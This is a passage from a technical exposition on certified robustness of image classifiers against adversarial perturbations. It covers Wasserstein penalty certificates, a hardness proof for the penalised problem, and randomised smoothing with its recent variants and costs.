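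For every price γ, the worst average loss over this ball is at most

γρ + the average of φ over the examples.

The best choice of γ makes this bound exact. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 3, the worst input is 0.219 from the clean one, so ρ = 0.219² ≈ 0.048. The bound is then 2.17 + 3 × 0.048 ≈ 2.31, which is the loss at the worst input. For ρ = 0.25, the same γ gives a bound of 2.92. This bound also holds for an adversary who can move the input by up to 0.5, but that adversary can only raise the loss to 2.59.

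Sinha and colleagues extend the certificate from the training examples to the distribution behind them by adding an error term that shrinks like 1/√n for n examples. They warn that for deep networks this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots. The bound for a fixed set of test examples doesn't need this term, but it still requires the true maximum of the penalised problem for every example.

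A certificate for a Wasserstein ball covers more perturbations than ordinary adversarial training requires, because limiting the perturbation of each example also limits the average. In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks usually limit each perturbation while many certificates limit only the average, so part of the gap between them comes from comparing different adversaries. Their attack can move some images further than ε, which makes its greater success hard to compare with that of attacks confined to the ε-ball.

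Le and colleagues also derive a certificate for ReLU networks, with a limit on average distance instead of average squared distance. The certificate is the average loss plus the limit times a Lipschitz constant, and they give conditions under which it is exact. The constant is a maximum over all on/off patterns that can occur, and computing such a constant exactly is NP-hard in general. This certificate therefore does not avoid the original difficulty, although they call their characterisation tractable.

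### Experiments and limits

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELUs, using a penalty weight γ of about 0.37. The penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Every training method they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Against small perturbations, the penalised method matched or outperformed training with FGSM and PGD. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

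When the penalty on perturbations was halved to give the adversary a larger budget, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images. According to the paper, the method then becomes a heuristic like the others. Under large perturbations, it did worse than methods that train against maximum-norm attacks, especially when the attack also used that norm.

The convergence guarantee does not cover the maximum norm. The squared maximum norm depends only on the coordinate that has moved furthest, so subtracting it does not add downward curvature in every direction. Sinha and colleagues offer a separate algorithm for this case, but they do not guarantee that it finds the worst input. The lack of a guarantee is a serious limitation because most of the image experiments described so far use maximum-norm boxes.

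It is also hard to confirm that the penalty is high enough. L depends on the weights, so it changes during training, and it must bound the curvature everywhere the inner search might reach. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the curvature at each training example. This can reveal a penalty that is too low, but it does not rule out higher curvature a short distance away.

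Another experiment applied the approach to a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. When gravity was stronger than in training, the controller trained with penalised perturbations kept the pole up for an average of 398.5 out of 400 steps, compared with 189.8 for an ordinary controller. The result supports training against perturbations, but it doesn't test the guarantee for smooth networks because the controller used a table of values instead of a neural network.

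### Is the penalised problem hard for ReLU networks?

Sinha and colleagues state that the penalised inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and cite their Lemma 2. But that lemma is about maximising the loss over a box, with no penalty. Adding a penalty could make the problem easier, so the claim needs its own proof. The proof below does not appear in the paper.

Take the Max-Cut network f for a graph with n vertices, whose maximum over the unit box is the size of the largest cut. Multiply its output by a number λ, restrict the inputs to the unit box, and centre the penalty at (½, …, ½). Let P be the maximum of

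λf(x) − γ‖x − (½, …, ½)‖².

The penalty is never negative, so P is at most λ times the largest cut. At the corner that corresponds to the largest cut, every coordinate is ½ away from the centre, so the penalty is γn/4. Therefore

λ·MaxCut − γn/4 ≤ P ≤ λ·MaxCut.

Dividing by λ shows that the largest cut lies between P/λ and P/λ + γn/(4λ). If λ > γn/4, this interval is shorter than 1 and contains only one whole number, which must be the largest cut. A fast algorithm for the penalised problem would therefore solve Max-Cut.

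For the seven-cycle network with γ = 2, any λ above 3.5 works. With λ = 4, the maximum is P = 21, reached with six inputs at 0 or 1 and the seventh at ½, where the penalty is 2 × 6/4 = 3. The largest cut is a whole number between 21/4 = 5.25 and 5.25 + 0.875 = 6.125, so it is 6. The argument also works for cross-entropy if λf is the wrong class's lead and λ > γn/4 + log 2, because the loss is then between λf and λf + log 2.

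Without the box constraint, the penalised problem is hard for every penalty weight γ > 0, even with λ = 1. The output of a one-hidden-layer network without biases, such as the Max-Cut network, scales in proportion to distance from the origin along any ray. If K is the maximum of such a network over the Euclidean ball of radius 1, its maximum over a ball of radius r is rK. With the clean input at the origin, the penalised optimum is therefore the maximum of rK − γr² over r ≥ 0, which is K²/(4γ) if K is positive. Computing this optimum would give K, and Froese and colleagues report that computing K is NP-hard even for convex networks without biases.

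Smooth activations alone do not remove the hardness. Bournez and colleagues proved this for the box problem with nearly all smooth activations in use, and the Max-Cut argument extends the result to the penalised problem. We can replace each ReLU(z) with the scaled softplus log(1 + e^(Kz))/K, which is larger by at most 0.7/K. A graph with m edges needs 2m units, so K = 14m keeps the total error in f to at most 0.1. The interval for the largest cut grows by 0.1, and it still contains only one whole number if γn/(4λ) is below 0.9.

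The softplus version of the seven-cycle network has K = 98. With λ = 4 and γ = 2, the penalised maximum still gives the size of the largest cut, which is 6. But this network's L is about 745, so the guarantee for gradient ascent requires a penalty coefficient above 373. With a coefficient that large, the problem is easy, but the adversary leaves the input unchanged, because the gradient at the clean input is zero and the clean input is therefore the only maximum.

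The small robustness budget therefore makes the penalised problem easy. The guarantee requires both a smooth activation, which gives the loss a finite L, and a penalty coefficient that is high relative to L.

### Certifying a majority vote under noise

The penalised method changes what the adversary can do. Randomised smoothing leaves the adversary alone and changes the classifier. Let h be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x and returns the class that h gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method. If the most common class has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other class has probability at most p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same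 within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof shows that, of all base classifiers with the given p_A, the one a perturbation hurts most is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. After a shift of length r, the probability of this classifier's top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to ½. The theorem assumes nothing about h, so it applies to ReLU networks of any size.

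This does not contradict the hardness results, because the certificate does not establish whether the base network is robust. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and is correct everywhere except between 0.30 and 0.31. An adversary who can move the clean input 0 by 0.305 will fool it. But noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input into that interval less than 0.7% of the time, so the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy inputs, is correct at 0 with a certified radius of 1.24. Smoothing does this without searching for the inputs that the base classifier gets wrong.

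Estimating a probability requires only samples, rather than the search needed to find a worst case, and the number of samples for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs or ReLUs. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and uses a statistical lower bound on p_A. The certificate can therefore be wrong with a small probability, which the user chooses.

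Certifying a large radius takes many samples. Even if the network assigns the same class to all of 1,950 noisy copies, p_A is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9965 at 99.9% confidence, so for σ = 0.5 the certified radius cannot exceed 1.35. A hundred times as many samples would raise this limit to only 1.99.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of clean images and certifiably correct on 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was correct on 44% of clean images and certifiably correct on 12% at radius 3.

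### Recent results for smoothing

One way to reduce this loss of accuracy is to remove the noise before classifying. Diffusion-denoised smoothing does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that errors in the diffusion model's noise estimate produce images unlike the classifier's training images. They search for especially damaging noise with a procedure similar to PGD and train the classifier on the results. The search may miss the worst noise, but the certificate remains valid because the theorem holds for any base classifier. They report new best certified accuracies for Euclidean perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

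*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead chooses the noise level separately for each input. The guarantee holds if the chosen level is constant in a neighbourhood of the input, because otherwise an adversary could change the noise level along with the image. The method improved accuracy over earlier noise-adapting methods by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%.

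The computation needed for sampling is still a problem for deployment. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, used 2,000 runs of the network per ImageNet image, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. At radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5, smoothing certified the answer on 70.1% of images, and the answer was both certified and correct on 56.1%. They then replaced the certificate with a test that needs one run, calibrated on a separate set of images so that on average it approves a changed answer for at most 5% of inputs.

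| Method | Answers certified | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average over images |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average over images |

An average guarantee provides much weaker security than a guarantee for each input. If the fast test approves 56% of inputs, limiting wrong approvals to 5% of all inputs would still allow almost one in eleven approvals to be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the guarantee need not hold for any particular image, class or group of images.

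Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies Euclidean balls, so it gives weak guarantees for maximum-norm boxes in high dimensions. With d inputs, the corners of a box of radius ε are a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, covering the box requires a certified radius of 0.43 when ε = 2/255 and 1.74 when ε = 8/255. An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs requires a radius of 12.2 when ε = 8/255. At that image size, the radius of 0.14 in the table covers only boxes with ε up to about 0.09/255, less than a tenth of one brightness step per pixel.
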